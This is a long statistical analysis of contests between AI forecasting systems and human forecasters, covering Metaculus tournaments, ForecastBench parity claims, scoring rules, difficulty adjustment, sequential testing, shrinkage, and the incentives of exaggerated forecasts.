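The bots may have improved during those four seasons without catching up. Metaculus kept one bot running on GPT-4o, with only small changes to its instructions and news source. The bot placed 4th of 55 in the first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, which suggests that the other bots were getting better. A similar bot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell less steadily, placing 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th in the same seasons. The professionals were changing too. They had practised working as a team and had better AI tools for their research, so the contest compares AI systems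 working alone with people who may use AI.

The bots' score improved by 18.8 points from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026. The standard error of that change is 4.7 points, so the improvement is four standard errors and unlikely to be luck. Even if shared causes had halved the effective number of questions in both seasons, the improvement would still be 2.8 standard errors.

But the bots scored worst in the second quarter of 2025, and starting from the worst of four noisy results tends to exaggerate an improvement. Measured from the average of −14.9, the improvement was 13.7 points, with a standard error of 3.1.

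The mix of questions also changed. The bots had done worst on multiple-choice questions, and spring 2026 had fewer of them.

| Type of question | Questions, second quarter of 2025 | Bots' score | Questions, spring 2026 | Bots' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 55 | −14.8 | 63 | −2.5 |
| Multiple-choice | 17 | −32.9 | 9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | 21 | −23.2 | 27 | +3.5 |

If we apply the spring mix to the 2025 scores, the bots' 2025 average becomes −18.7 instead of −20.0, so the change of mix explains only about 1.3 points of the improvement. The bots improved on all three question types, although Metaculus advises against giving the separate results much weight. For example, the bots' lead on numeric questions is based on only 27 questions.

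The spread of the scores also fell, from 42 points per question to 18. Luck affects a paired comparison less when the two forecasts are closer, so this suggests that the teams' forecasts had become more alike. But a few surprising outcomes can change the spread considerably, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the summer contest also had about 100 shared questions, its spread was about 32 points.

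### Have the bots caught up?

The spring result does not show that the two teams are equal, and Metaculus warns against calling it a tie. With 99 questions and a standard deviation of 18 points, the contest had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was about 5 points or more. The interval includes the professionals being ahead by 4.87 points and the bots being ahead by 2.37.

Confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions. At 99 questions per season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years, during which the bots would change many times. If the teams were exactly equal, though, about 710 questions would give an 80% chance of confirming that they are within 2 points of each other.

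The summer result adds little precision. Confirming a true gap of 0.26 points would take about 1,200 times as many questions as that season had. If the true gap was the same in spring and summer, combining the two results gives −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. This rules out a gap close to the one in 2025, but either side could still have a modest advantage.

In the spring results, the professionals also had the better score on 64% of the questions, which would be unlikely if each team had an even chance of winning each question. But this count is no substitute for the average score, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins and a less accurate forecaster can win most of the questions. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.85, the bots forecast 0.85 and the professionals forecast 0.90. The bots score 5.7 points less than the professionals if the event happens and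 40.5 points more if it doesn't. They do worse on 85% of such questions but lead by an average of 1.2 points.

The near-tie is also between two teams, and no single entrant runs the ten-bot combination that did so well in spring. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 in the same analysis. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots were added, and in summer the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A single AI system will probably be less accurate than the ten-bot team.

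### Who is the best individual forecaster?

Metaculus also ranks bots and professionals as individuals on the shared questions. All ten professionals beat every bot in the second quarter of 2025, and nine of the ten did in spring 2026. In summer, only four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

These counts exaggerate small differences. In spring, the ten professionals had an average peer score of 22.6, and the highest-ranked bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5, with a 95% interval of 14.4 to 26.5. The professionals' results also weren't independent, because they could read one another's forecasts before a question closed. If one of them found decisive evidence, several could benefit from it.

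The drop from nine professionals to four is similarly hard to interpret. The number of bots rose from 173 in spring to 274 in summer, so more of them could finish near the top by luck. The team comparison doesn't have this problem, because Metaculus chooses the bots using separate questions.

It is easier to tell which bots belong in the top group than to rank them within it. GreeneiBot2 won the spring bot tournament with an average peer score of 18.9 and an interval from 15.2 to 22.6. The ninth-place bot averaged 13.2, with an interval from 9.2 to 17.2. Metaculus concluded that none of the top ten bots was clearly better than the others.

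Of the ten bots that did best on the questions without professionals, six were also among the top ten bots on the shared questions. If the scores were all luck, fewer than one would be expected to appear on both lists. The overlap is good evidence that the bots differ in skill, but four of the top ten changed between the two sets of questions.

The comparison of underlying models is equally close. Among Metaculus's own bots in spring, the one using GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning averaged 11.3 against the others, ahead of one using Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 8.9 and one using GPT-5.2 at 8.6. The interval for the leader was 7.2 to 15.5, too wide to tell which of these models forecasts best. There is stronger evidence that extended reasoning helped. Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, and the version with more reasoning scored higher in all eight pairs. If each pair were an independent,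 fair coin flip, the chance of this would be 0.4%, but the pairs are not independent because all the bots answered the same questions.

### What does winning the Metaculus Cup show?

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament, mainly for human volunteers. Bots can take part but can't win prizes. Each Cup has about fifty questions (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places, and a system from the forecasting company Preseen came third.

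The summer Cup finished on September 5. AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. It was the first time an AI system had won. Preseen, which came third the previous season, did not make the top five.

Fifty questions are too few to identify the best entrant. In the spring bot tournament, the leading bot's peer scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 30 points. If scores in the Cup vary as much, an entrant's average over 50 questions has a standard error of about 4.2 points, twice the gap between the average professional and the best bot in spring.

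On August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including the top two. If those ten entrants had been equally skilled and their scores independent, AI systems would have taken the top two places 22% of the time. This result is therefore weak evidence that AI systems are better than the best people in the field.

The number of AI systems near the top is more informative. They held five of the top ten places, which suggests that the best of them compete well with strong volunteers, unless around half of the entrants were AI systems. This result doesn't show that they would beat the professionals, whom Metaculus tests separately. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these successes to exhibition matches and likewise says they don't prove equality. The next Cup opened on August 28 and runs until January 1, 2027.

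Supporters of AI forecasting also point to trading profits. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Hindustan Times ranks this as the sixth-best return in the market's history. If every bet were fair, a trader using any strategy would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money that many times. Such a profit is strong evidence of skill in a trader chosen in advance, but weaker evidence in one who became known because of the profit, since a million traders gambling that aggressively could include up to about 18 such winners by luck alone.

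### Parity on ForecastBench

Software generates half the questions in each ForecastBench round, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters.

The claim depends on tests that found no significant difference. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI. It was 0.15 and 0.16 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These correspond to gaps of about 0.2 standard errors for Cassi's system and about 1 for the other three. The institute did not report an equivalence test, and it described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

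The human data in this comparison is limited and old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on July 21, 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. The overall score gives these 57 questions the same total weight as 521 results on the software-generated questions.

The AI systems answered later questions than the superforecasters, so ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters beat that price by 0.0173 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354), and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403).

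Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is therefore 0.0047. Because the two answered different questions, little of the chance variation in their scores cancels in the difference. If the two results are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.012 and an interval from −0.020 to 0.029. The superforecasters could be better by 0.02, more than their measured lead over the market. Confirming a true difference of 0.0047 with this design would take about 55 times as many questions on each side, or about 3,100 resolved market questions for the superforecasters.

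Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* states that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and cites ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as examples. Both results are consistent with rough equality, but neither is based on enough questions to show that AI systems are better.

### Do the systems add anything to the market price?

ForecastBench shows its entrants a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so an AI system could score well by copying that price. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it had been shown.

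Dominus tested 527 entries against the market. After correction for multiple comparisons, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test used the market price on the due date, which incorporates ten more days of news than the price the entrants had seen, although Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they had seen. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entrant that copied the price it was shown would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the newer price and, with enough questions, would be counted as significantly worse than the market.

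A comparison with the older price is fairer to the entrants. ForecastBench publishes scores on an index where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 0.5 gets 50. Dominus estimates the following scores on market questions:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Institute's basic models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| Institute's basic models, given the market price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
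| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute's basic models would have done better by repeating the market price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than copying the price would have. Most of the systems therefore show no sign of adding information to the market price. Even when a system does, a high score may still come largely from the price.

Dominus considered only two entries' leads over the market worth reading without the correction, those of Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that this is fair because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out after it had reached the top of the ranking. Luck on the same questions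 could have produced both the top ranking and the low p-value.

Comparing index values from different dates can also mislead. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. It fell because the index also depends on the difficulty of the current pool of questions, which had increased. This affects all entries on a given date, so it doesn't explain why Cassi's system moved ahead.

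### Were the superforecasters at a disadvantage?

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The most important is that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The institute says the statistical adjustment connecting the two becomes less reliable over time. The old forecasts also can't show how well superforecasters would do now, with two more years of practice and better AI tools.

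Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little, whereas they usually discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. ForecastBench may therefore show that an AI system matches the median of individual forecasts made once, but not that it matches such a team. Metaculus's professionals could discuss their forecasts, and the bots still came close to them.

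The objection that AI systems copied market prices is a weaker defence of the human forecasters because they saw prices too. Dominus found that all 90 market questions in the human set came with a price, and one superforecaster wrote that the price of 36% seemed about right. Both sides could start from the same information, though they may have used it differently.

Good Judgment also criticises the choice of questions. One of the market questions was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment considers this closer to a data exercise than to the unusual geopolitical problems its clients bring. A good score on such questions may be weak evidence of performance on those problems, which have less data. The objection applies to both sides' scores and does not show which side would do better on different questions.

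As counter-evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. An AI system did about as well as the market, which Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten. But the test was a backtest, and it covers little more than a dozen decisions, because the Federal Reserve normally makes eight a year. In September 2025 the superforecasters gave a rate cut a probability of 100%, compared with a little over 90% in the market. One such success is weak evidence of better judgment. If the market's probability was 92%, the superforecasters gained about 8 points on the head-to-head scale by being right, and would have lost an unlimited number by being wrong.

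The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but the results do not seem to be out as of early December. If people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, comparing them will no longer depend on a two-year extrapolation. Assuming the differences between their scores vary as much as those between the superforecasters and the market did in 2024 (a standard deviation of about 0.065), a full set of 250 resolved market questions would give 80% power to detect a gap of 0.012. Detecting a gap of 0.0047, the size of Cassi's lead, with the same power would take about 1,500 questions.

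## How can more be learned from the same few questions?

Few contests will have 1,500 shared questions, so it matters how much each question reveals about the forecasters. Organisers can choose a more sensitive scoring rule, correct for the difficulty of the questions, or pull noisy scores towards an average. They can also have AI systems write more questions, or take old ones from prediction market archives.

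### Brier score or log score?

If every question has the same true probability p, the choice between the Brier score and the log score hardly matters. When a perfect forecaster is compared with one whose forecasts are off by a small amount, switching from the Brier score to the log score multiplies both the perfect forecaster's expected lead and the standard deviation of that lead by 1/(2p(1 − p)), so their ratio stays the same.

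| Per question | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead | e² | e²/(2p(1 − p)) |
| Standard deviation of the paired difference | 2e√(p(1 − p)) | e/√(p(1 − p)) |
| Ratio of lead to luck | e/(2√(p(1 − p))) | e/(2√(p(1 − p))) |

Larger errors change little. If each forecaster gives the same probability for every question, which forecaster leads depends only on how many events happen, and the two rules differ only in the count at which the lead changes. In the earthquake example from Serafini and colleagues, the log score led to the right preference 30% of the time and the Brier score 21%. The whole difference comes from the case of exactly 12 earthquakes. The expected number of earthquakes is 10 under the true forecast and 3.3 under its rival, and the true forecast takes the lead above 6.7 on the Brier score and above 6.1 on the log score. After 12 earthquakes, the 95% interval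 for the expected number starts at 6.2, which is above the log score's threshold but below the Brier score's. If the lower forecast is the true one, both rules lead to the right preference 15% of the time.

The log score has an advantage when the true probability p varies across questions. Errors are easier to detect when p is near 0 or 1, so those questions should get more weight. The best weight for a paired difference is proportional to its expected value divided by its variance, which for small errors under the Brier score is 1/(4p(1 − p)). The log score applies this weighting automatically, because for small errors its paired difference is roughly the Brier difference divided by 2p(1 − p).

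Suppose a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability, competes with a rival on 100 questions. For 50 of them the true probability is 0.5 and the rival says 0.6. For the other 50 it is 0.05 and the rival says 0.10. The perfect forecaster loses 20% of such contests on the Brier score and 16% on the log score. Matching that 16% with the Brier score would take over a third more questions.

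A deeper reason for this efficiency is that, when the questions are independent, comparing two forecasters' total log scores amounts to a likelihood-ratio test. Each forecaster's log scores then add up to the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the whole set of outcomes, so the difference between the totals is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If one forecaster's total is 3 higher, the outcomes were e³, or about 20, times as probable under their forecasts as under the other's. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test has more power than the likelihood-ratio test to decide which of two fully specified sets of probabilities is the true one.

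The lemma doesn't strictly apply to real forecasters, because both are wrong to some degree, and one extreme miss can then decide which one scores better. Suppose one forecaster is perfect on 99 questions with true probabilities of 0.5, and the other is off by 0.1 on all of them. The first has an expected total lead of 2.0 on the log score. On the hundredth question, the first gives 0.001, the second gives 0.05, and the event happens. The first forecaster loses 3.9 relative to the second and will probably finish behind. On the Brier score, the first forecaster's expected lead is 0.99, and it loses only 0.10 of that on the miss. The miss is real evidence of overconfidence, but we can infer little from it about the other 99 questions.

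One remedy is to put a floor under the log score. Choe and Ramdas consider raising the probability given to the actual outcome to a small constant whenever it is lower, but they point out that the score is then no longer proper. With a floor of 0.01, someone who believes the probability is 0.001 can expect a slightly better score by reporting 0. Moving every report into the range from 0.01 to 0.99 before scoring avoids this. An honest report then always gets the best expected score, though for extreme beliefs other reports tie with it.

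The Brier and log scores also rank errors differently for rare events. Serafini and colleagues show that under the Brier score, a forecast of 0 has a better expected score than any forecast above twice the true probability. If a disaster has a probability of 0.001, a forecaster who says 0 therefore has a better expected score than one who says 0.003. In their simulation for Italy, forecasts at a thousandth of the true probabilities did better on the Brier score than forecasts at four times the true probabilities. The log score reversed that order, which makes it the better choice when underestimating a risk is dangerous.

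### Adjusting for difficult questions

*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in seven language models' Brier scores to differences between questions, 0.5% to differences between models, and the remaining 14.3% to everything else. The differences between questions cancel out when two models answer the same ones. Otherwise they add noise, and the comparison needs about seven times as many questions for the same precision.

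Adjusting scores for question difficulty is meant to recover some of that precision. The simplest adjustment subtracts a reference forecaster's score on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of human forecasting tournaments, uses the median of the preceding 11 forecasts by different people as its reference.

ForecastBench needs an adjustment because its entrants arrive months apart. The method, described by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, starts by estimating the difficulty of each question. For a market question, the difficulty is the market price's own Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the next step: subtract the question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score and add the average difficulty of all questions. ForecastBench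 then averages the results and converts them to its index. Dominus traces the calculation for the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score | 0.0830 |
| Market's Brier score on the same questions | 0.1003 |
| Difference | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of all market questions | 0.0769 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0596 |
| Index, 100 × (1 − √0.0596) | 75.6 |

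Questions generated from data series have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty by fitting a model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect (the difficulty) and noise. The model can compare forecasters who shared no questions. If A beats B by 0.02 on one set of questions and B beats C by 0.01 on another, the model implies that A is better than C by 0.03. If each of those two comparisons has a standard error of 0.01, the inferred one has a larger standard error of 0.014. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them was entirely extrapolated.

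The method assumes that the intermediaries' skill stays constant, but a language model's forecasts may get worse as its knowledge gets older. This decline would appear in the fitted model as harder questions, which would give newer entrants too much credit. ForecastBench therefore stops using a language model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking was known. Dominus reports the rank correlations between each method's results and the true ranking, where 1 means the same order:

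| Method | Rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Unadjusted Brier score | 0.64 |

This is good evidence that the adjustment helps when forecasters answer different questions. It is weaker evidence that the adjustment ranks the top forecasters correctly, because the correlation across all forecasters can be 0.91 even if the wrong one ranks first. When two forecasters answer the same questions, the difficulty terms cancel and the adjustment adds nothing.

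Subtracting the market's score is fair only if a forecaster's expected lead over the market doesn't depend on the kind of question. Dominus found that when the market's squared error rises by 1, the average entrant's rises by only 0.67. This doesn't by itself prove that the subtraction is unfair, because a forecaster who is more cautious than the market would also show a ratio below 1. If the market's probability is 0.9 and the forecaster's is 0.8, the market's error is 0.80 higher when the event doesn't happen than when it does, and the forecaster's is 0.60 higher, a ratio of 0.75.

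Dominus's second test avoids this problem by grouping questions by the market price instead of the outcome. Entrants did best relative to the market when the price was near 0.5. The gap between the extreme groups was 0.035 for all entrants, and 0.013 for the 90 that beat the market or were statistically level with it. A forecaster who happened to get many uncertain questions would therefore receive too much credit. The superforecasters' mix of questions was nearly neutral, and correcting for it raised their lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

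Subtracting a reference score keeps a proper rule proper, provided the forecaster's own report doesn't affect the reference. Other comparisons with a reference can be improper. Some earthquake forecasting contests used a gambling score, which divides a forecaster's probability for the actual outcome by the field's average probability for it, then subtracts 1. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. For example, if the true probability is 0.2 and a large field averages 0.3, an honest report of 0.2 has an expected score of 0.05, while a report of 0 has an expected score of 0.14.

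Converting scores to an index causes a similar problem. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the Forecasting Research Institute first stated that its index is strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. A reader pointed out that for a single question the index reduces to the absolute error, which isn't proper. The institute agreed and published a correction explaining why the ForecastBench ranking is unaffected.

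*An IRT forecasting model* uses a more complex method from educational testing. It estimates each forecaster's expertise along with each question's difficulty and discrimination, meaning how well the question separates good forecasters from poor ones. The method can give more weight to informative questions, but it needs many forecasts on each question because it has more quantities to estimate.

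### Checking the results as they arrive

ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night, and anyone can look for the first day on which one system is significantly ahead. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single check whose date was chosen in advance. If two forecasters are equally good and someone tests for a difference after each of several equal batches of questions, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% with five batches, 19% with ten, and 37% with 100.

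Choe and Ramdas solve this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average difference. An organiser can therefore check the interval after every question and stop at any time.

The idea comes from gambling. A gambler might start with $1 and repeatedly bet that the Las Vegas odds are more accurate than FiveThirtyEight's baseball forecasts. If Vegas is no better on average, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40. Running the same test with bets on FiveThirtyEight brings the total error rate to at most 5%. After ten seasons, the wealth from betting on Vegas was $2,979, and the confidence sequence for Vegas's lead in Brier score ran from 0.0006 to 0.0027.

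The price is a wider interval. One of the paper's formulas gives a margin on either side of

√((V + ρ) ln((V + ρ)/(α²ρ))) / n,

where n is the number of questions, α is 0.05 for a 95% sequence, and ρ is a constant chosen in advance to make the interval narrowest at a particular length. For V, one can use the sum of the squared disagreements between the two forecasters, as in MacKay's bound on luck. The table assumes a typical disagreement of 0.1 and sets ρ to 0.12, which makes the interval narrowest at about 100 questions.

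| Questions | Ordinary 95% margin | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.036 | ±0.058 |
| 100 | ±0.020 | ±0.030 |
| 400 | ±0.010 | ±0.016 |
| 1,500 | ±0.005 | ±0.009 |

At 100 questions, the confidence sequence is about 1.5 times as wide as the ordinary interval, and it would need about 2.4 times as many questions to be as narrow. The calculation must use the disagreements, because if it used only the fact that a Brier difference lies between −1 and 1, the margin at 100 questions would be ±0.30. Choe and Ramdas also offer a version that adapts to the observed spread of the score differences, and they used it for the baseball games.

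In their simulation of 10,000 outcomes with sharply changing probabilities, these sequences contained the true difference throughout every run. The chance that an ordinary interval had missed it at least once rose far above 5%.

The method assumes that outcomes arrive one at a time, with each forecast scored before the next outcome. In AI contests, systems often answer dozens of questions before any resolves. Choe and Ramdas treat such delayed outcomes separately, and call constructing a confidence sequence for the average difference in that setting a challenging open problem. Related questions that are open at the same time can therefore still make the interval too narrow.

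An organiser who will analyse the results only once, at the end of a season, should use the ordinary interval. One who commits to five equally spaced checks can require a lead of 2.41 standard errors at each, which widens the interval less than a confidence sequence would.

### Pulling scores towards the average

Shrinkage corrects for the luck in a leader's score by moving every score towards the group's average. In Choe and Ramdas's baseball study, for example, one baseline starts each season with a team's winning percentage from the year before, moved a third of the way towards the mean.

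How far to pull each score toward the average depends on how much of the spread in the scores is luck. Suppose 20 AI systems each answer 100 questions. Their average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.010, and luck gives each one a standard error of 0.008. Variances add, so the true scores have a variance of 0.010² − 0.008², or 0.006². Each score should therefore keep 0.006²/0.010², or 36%, of its distance from the average. If the leader scores 0.020 better than average, the best estimate of its true lead over the average is about 0.007.

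Shrinkage reduces the typical error of the estimates across the group from 0.008 to 0.0048. Achieving that without shrinkage would take 2.8 times as many questions. When every system has the same number of questions, shrinkage narrows the gaps between systems but doesn't change their ranking. If the numbers differ, it can also change the ranking. For example, a system that is 0.015 better than average over 400 questions has a standard error of only 0.004, so it keeps 69% of its lead over the average, or 0.010. This puts it ahead of the apparent leader.

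A model's lead needs less shrinkage when all the models answer the same questions. With the variances in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, a model should keep about 78% of its lead after 100 shared questions, but only about 33% if each model answered a different set of 100.

Shrinkage assumes that the systems form one group and that their true scores roughly follow a bell curve. If an exceptional new model enters a field of older ones, shrinkage will pull its score too far toward the average until it has a long record. The spread of true skill is also hard to estimate from a few systems, so with five bots the 36% in the example could easily be far off.

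### Writing questions automatically

Shrinkage makes better use of existing questions, but it can't replace new ones. Software can produce thousands of new questions with little effort, though many may be too easy. For example, one ForecastBench question from September 2025 asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming world record a month later. When two forecasters give nearly the same probability, their scores barely differ, so the question is almost no help in determining which forecaster is better.

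The questions AI agents wrote for Bosse and colleagues are more varied. Outside experts reviewed a sample of 149 and accepted about 75%. They judged about 17% trivial or uninteresting and about 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. If the trivial or uninteresting questions provided no information, the full set of 1,499 would be as informative as about 1,250 good questions, a modest loss. The flawed questions are a more serious problem, because if one is resolved incorrectly, the worse forecast gets the better score.

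The team also noticed that many questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, and the answer was almost always no. A model that has learned how slowly institutions act will score better on all of these questions. This skill is real but narrow, so a set with hundreds of such questions could exaggerate the model's advantage on other kinds of questions.

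### Using questions that have already resolved

Old prediction-market questions are even more plentiful. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* drew its 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets. The models saw only the question and had no search tool, so answers could leak only through their training data. To test for this, the paper separated questions that resolved by the end of 2024 from those that resolved on or after June 30, 2025.

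The later group had about 1,500 questions, enough to detect fairly small differences. Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score was significantly worse than the older Opus 4.1's, by 0.009. But some of the later questions may have resolved before some models' training cutoffs, which the paper lists as July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Any leaked answers don't seem to have helped much, since Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.189 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.186.

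Even a small leak of answers can distort a comparison between models. Suppose a model knows the answers to 5% of the questions, and its Brier score on them is 0 instead of 0.20. Its average score improves by 0.01, as much as it would from removing an error of 0.1 on every question. With 3,000 questions and a typical disagreement of 0.1 between two models, the standard error of the difference in their average scores is about 0.002, so the false advantage would look highly significant.

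Dividing a large set of questions into topics also makes each average depend more on luck, because it covers fewer questions. The paper concludes that the topic matters more than the choice among Claude models, partly because each model's scores vary widely between topics. But its later group has only 34 questions on geopolitics, on which Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. If single scores have a standard deviation of about 0.25, an average over 34 questions has a standard error of about 0.04. Comparing each model's best topic with its worst exaggerates the spread further, because luck helps decide which topics come out best and worst, as with the best of many prompts.

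FutureSearch developed its bot mostly on resolved questions because live tournaments give feedback too slowly. It uses live tournaments and ForecastBench as the authoritative test. Leaked information about outcomes can distort the choice of version during development, but it can't improve the chosen version's score on events that haven't happened yet.

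## When does an extreme or overconfident forecast pay?

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, exaggerating a probability worsens the expected score. But over a few dozen questions, an exaggerated forecast can have a good chance of scoring best. Whether exaggerating is worthwhile depends on how the organiser rewards the forecasters.

### The forecast closer to the observed frequency wins

Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability q on every question, and a fraction f of the events happen. The average Brier score is then

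f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² = f(1 − f) + (q − f)².

The first term is the same for everyone who answers those questions. So if two forecasters each give a constant probability, the one closer to the observed frequency f gets the better score, and which one that is depends on whether f is above or below the midpoint of their forecasts. The true probability affects the result only through the number of events that happen.

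Suppose 30 independent questions each have a true probability of 0.8. One forecaster honestly says 0.80 for each, and another says 0.90. The second gets the better Brier score if more than 85% of the events happen, because 0.85 is halfway between the two forecasts. That requires at least 26 events, or at most four failures. Six failures are expected, but the chance of four or fewer is about 26%. With exactly four, the honest forecaster's average Brier score is 0.120 and the overconfident forecaster's is 0.117.

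Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's chance of winning against one honest rival who holds the same belief, but raises it against 20 such rivals. With one rival, an honest report of 0.80 ties, which is worth half a win, while a report of 0.90 wins only 26% of the time. If all 21 forecasters report 0.80, they tie, and each has a 1-in-21 chance (4.8%) of first place. A forecaster who reports 0.90 instead beats all 20 rivals whenever at most four events fail to happen, which is 26% of the time. The expected score is worse by 0.01 per question, but the chance of winning is more than five times as high.

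A smaller exaggeration wins even more often. Any report above 0.80 and up to 0.86 wins when at most five events fail, which happens 43% of the time.

Understating the probability works almost as well here. A report of 0.70 wins if at least eight events fail, which has a 24% chance. When all the rivals agree, a forecaster gains by reporting either a higher or a lower probability than they do. The direction matters more when there are fewer questions. On a single question, a report of 0.81 beats the group 80% of the time and a report of 0.79 only 20%. The direction also matters when the rivals disagree, because the winning score is then usually low. Always reporting 0.70 gives an average score of at least 0.09, while always reporting 0.90 can give one as low as 0.01.

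The temptation to exaggerate is stronger when forecasters can enter several contests. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* points out that forecasters can choose which of their results to publicise, so a bad finish may do them little harm. With three separate contests like the one above, the forecaster who says 0.90 has a 59% chance of winning at least one, compared with 14% for an honest forecaster.

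### Rare events

When events are rare, an overconfident forecaster can have a better than even chance of finishing ahead. Suppose 30 independent events each have a true probability of 2%. One forecaster says 2% for each and another says 0%. The halfway point between their forecasts is 1%, or 0.3 events out of 30, so the 0% forecaster wins if none of the events happens. The probability of that is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

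The honest forecaster has the better expected score, but only by 0.0004 per question. If none of the 30 events happens, the forecaster who says 0% leads by a total of 0.012. If one happens, that forecaster trails by 0.028. For up to 34 such questions, the chance that no event happens is above half, so the forecaster who says 0% leads more often than not despite having the worse expected score.

Many questions put to AI systems have one unlikely outcome, such as those in Bosse and colleagues' set about whether institutions will carry out announced plans. On many short sets of such questions, a system that rounds every small probability down to zero will score slightly better than one that reports its actual probabilities, until one of the unlikely outcomes happens.

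### What the log score changes

The log score punishes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does, but the forecaster who says 0.90 is ahead just as often. On each of the 30 questions, that forecaster gains ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118, on the honest forecaster if the event happens, and loses ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, if it doesn't. The total gains exceed the losses if at most four events fail to happen, which is the same limit as under the Brier score. The next table repeats the calculation for other reported probabilities, each compared with a forecaster who says 0.80, the true probability.

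| Report | Chance of being ahead, Brier score | Chance of being ahead, log score | Expected cost per question, Brier score | Expected cost per question, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 43% | 43% | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 0.90 | 26% | 26% | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| 0.95 | 12% | 12% | 0.023 | 0.140 |
| 0.99 | 12% | 1% | 0.036 | 0.429 |

Only the most extreme report is ahead less often under the log score than under the Brier score. A report of 0.99 can still be ahead after three failures under the Brier score, but after no more than one under the log score.

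In the rare-event example, a forecaster who says 0% gets a log score of minus infinity if any of the 30 events happens. A forecaster who says 0.1% avoids this, and still outscores one who says the true 2% by a total of 0.58 if none of the events happens, which is 55% of the time. If one event happens, the forecaster who says 0.1% is 2.4 behind.

A larger loss deters people only if they care about its size. For someone who only wants first place, finishing last is no worse than finishing second. The York mathematics department switched its football tournament to log scores after 2014, and MacKay reports that some players still staked everything on the last matches and finished with a score of minus infinity.

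### Rewards for thresholds, ranks and wins

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the reward rises linearly with the score. MacKay gives the example of a weather forecaster's bonus, which should be proportional to the Brier score rather than depend on passing a threshold.

A threshold can encourage either exaggeration or caution. Suppose a company pays a forecaster a bonus for an average Brier score below some limit on 30 questions, each with a true probability of 0.8.

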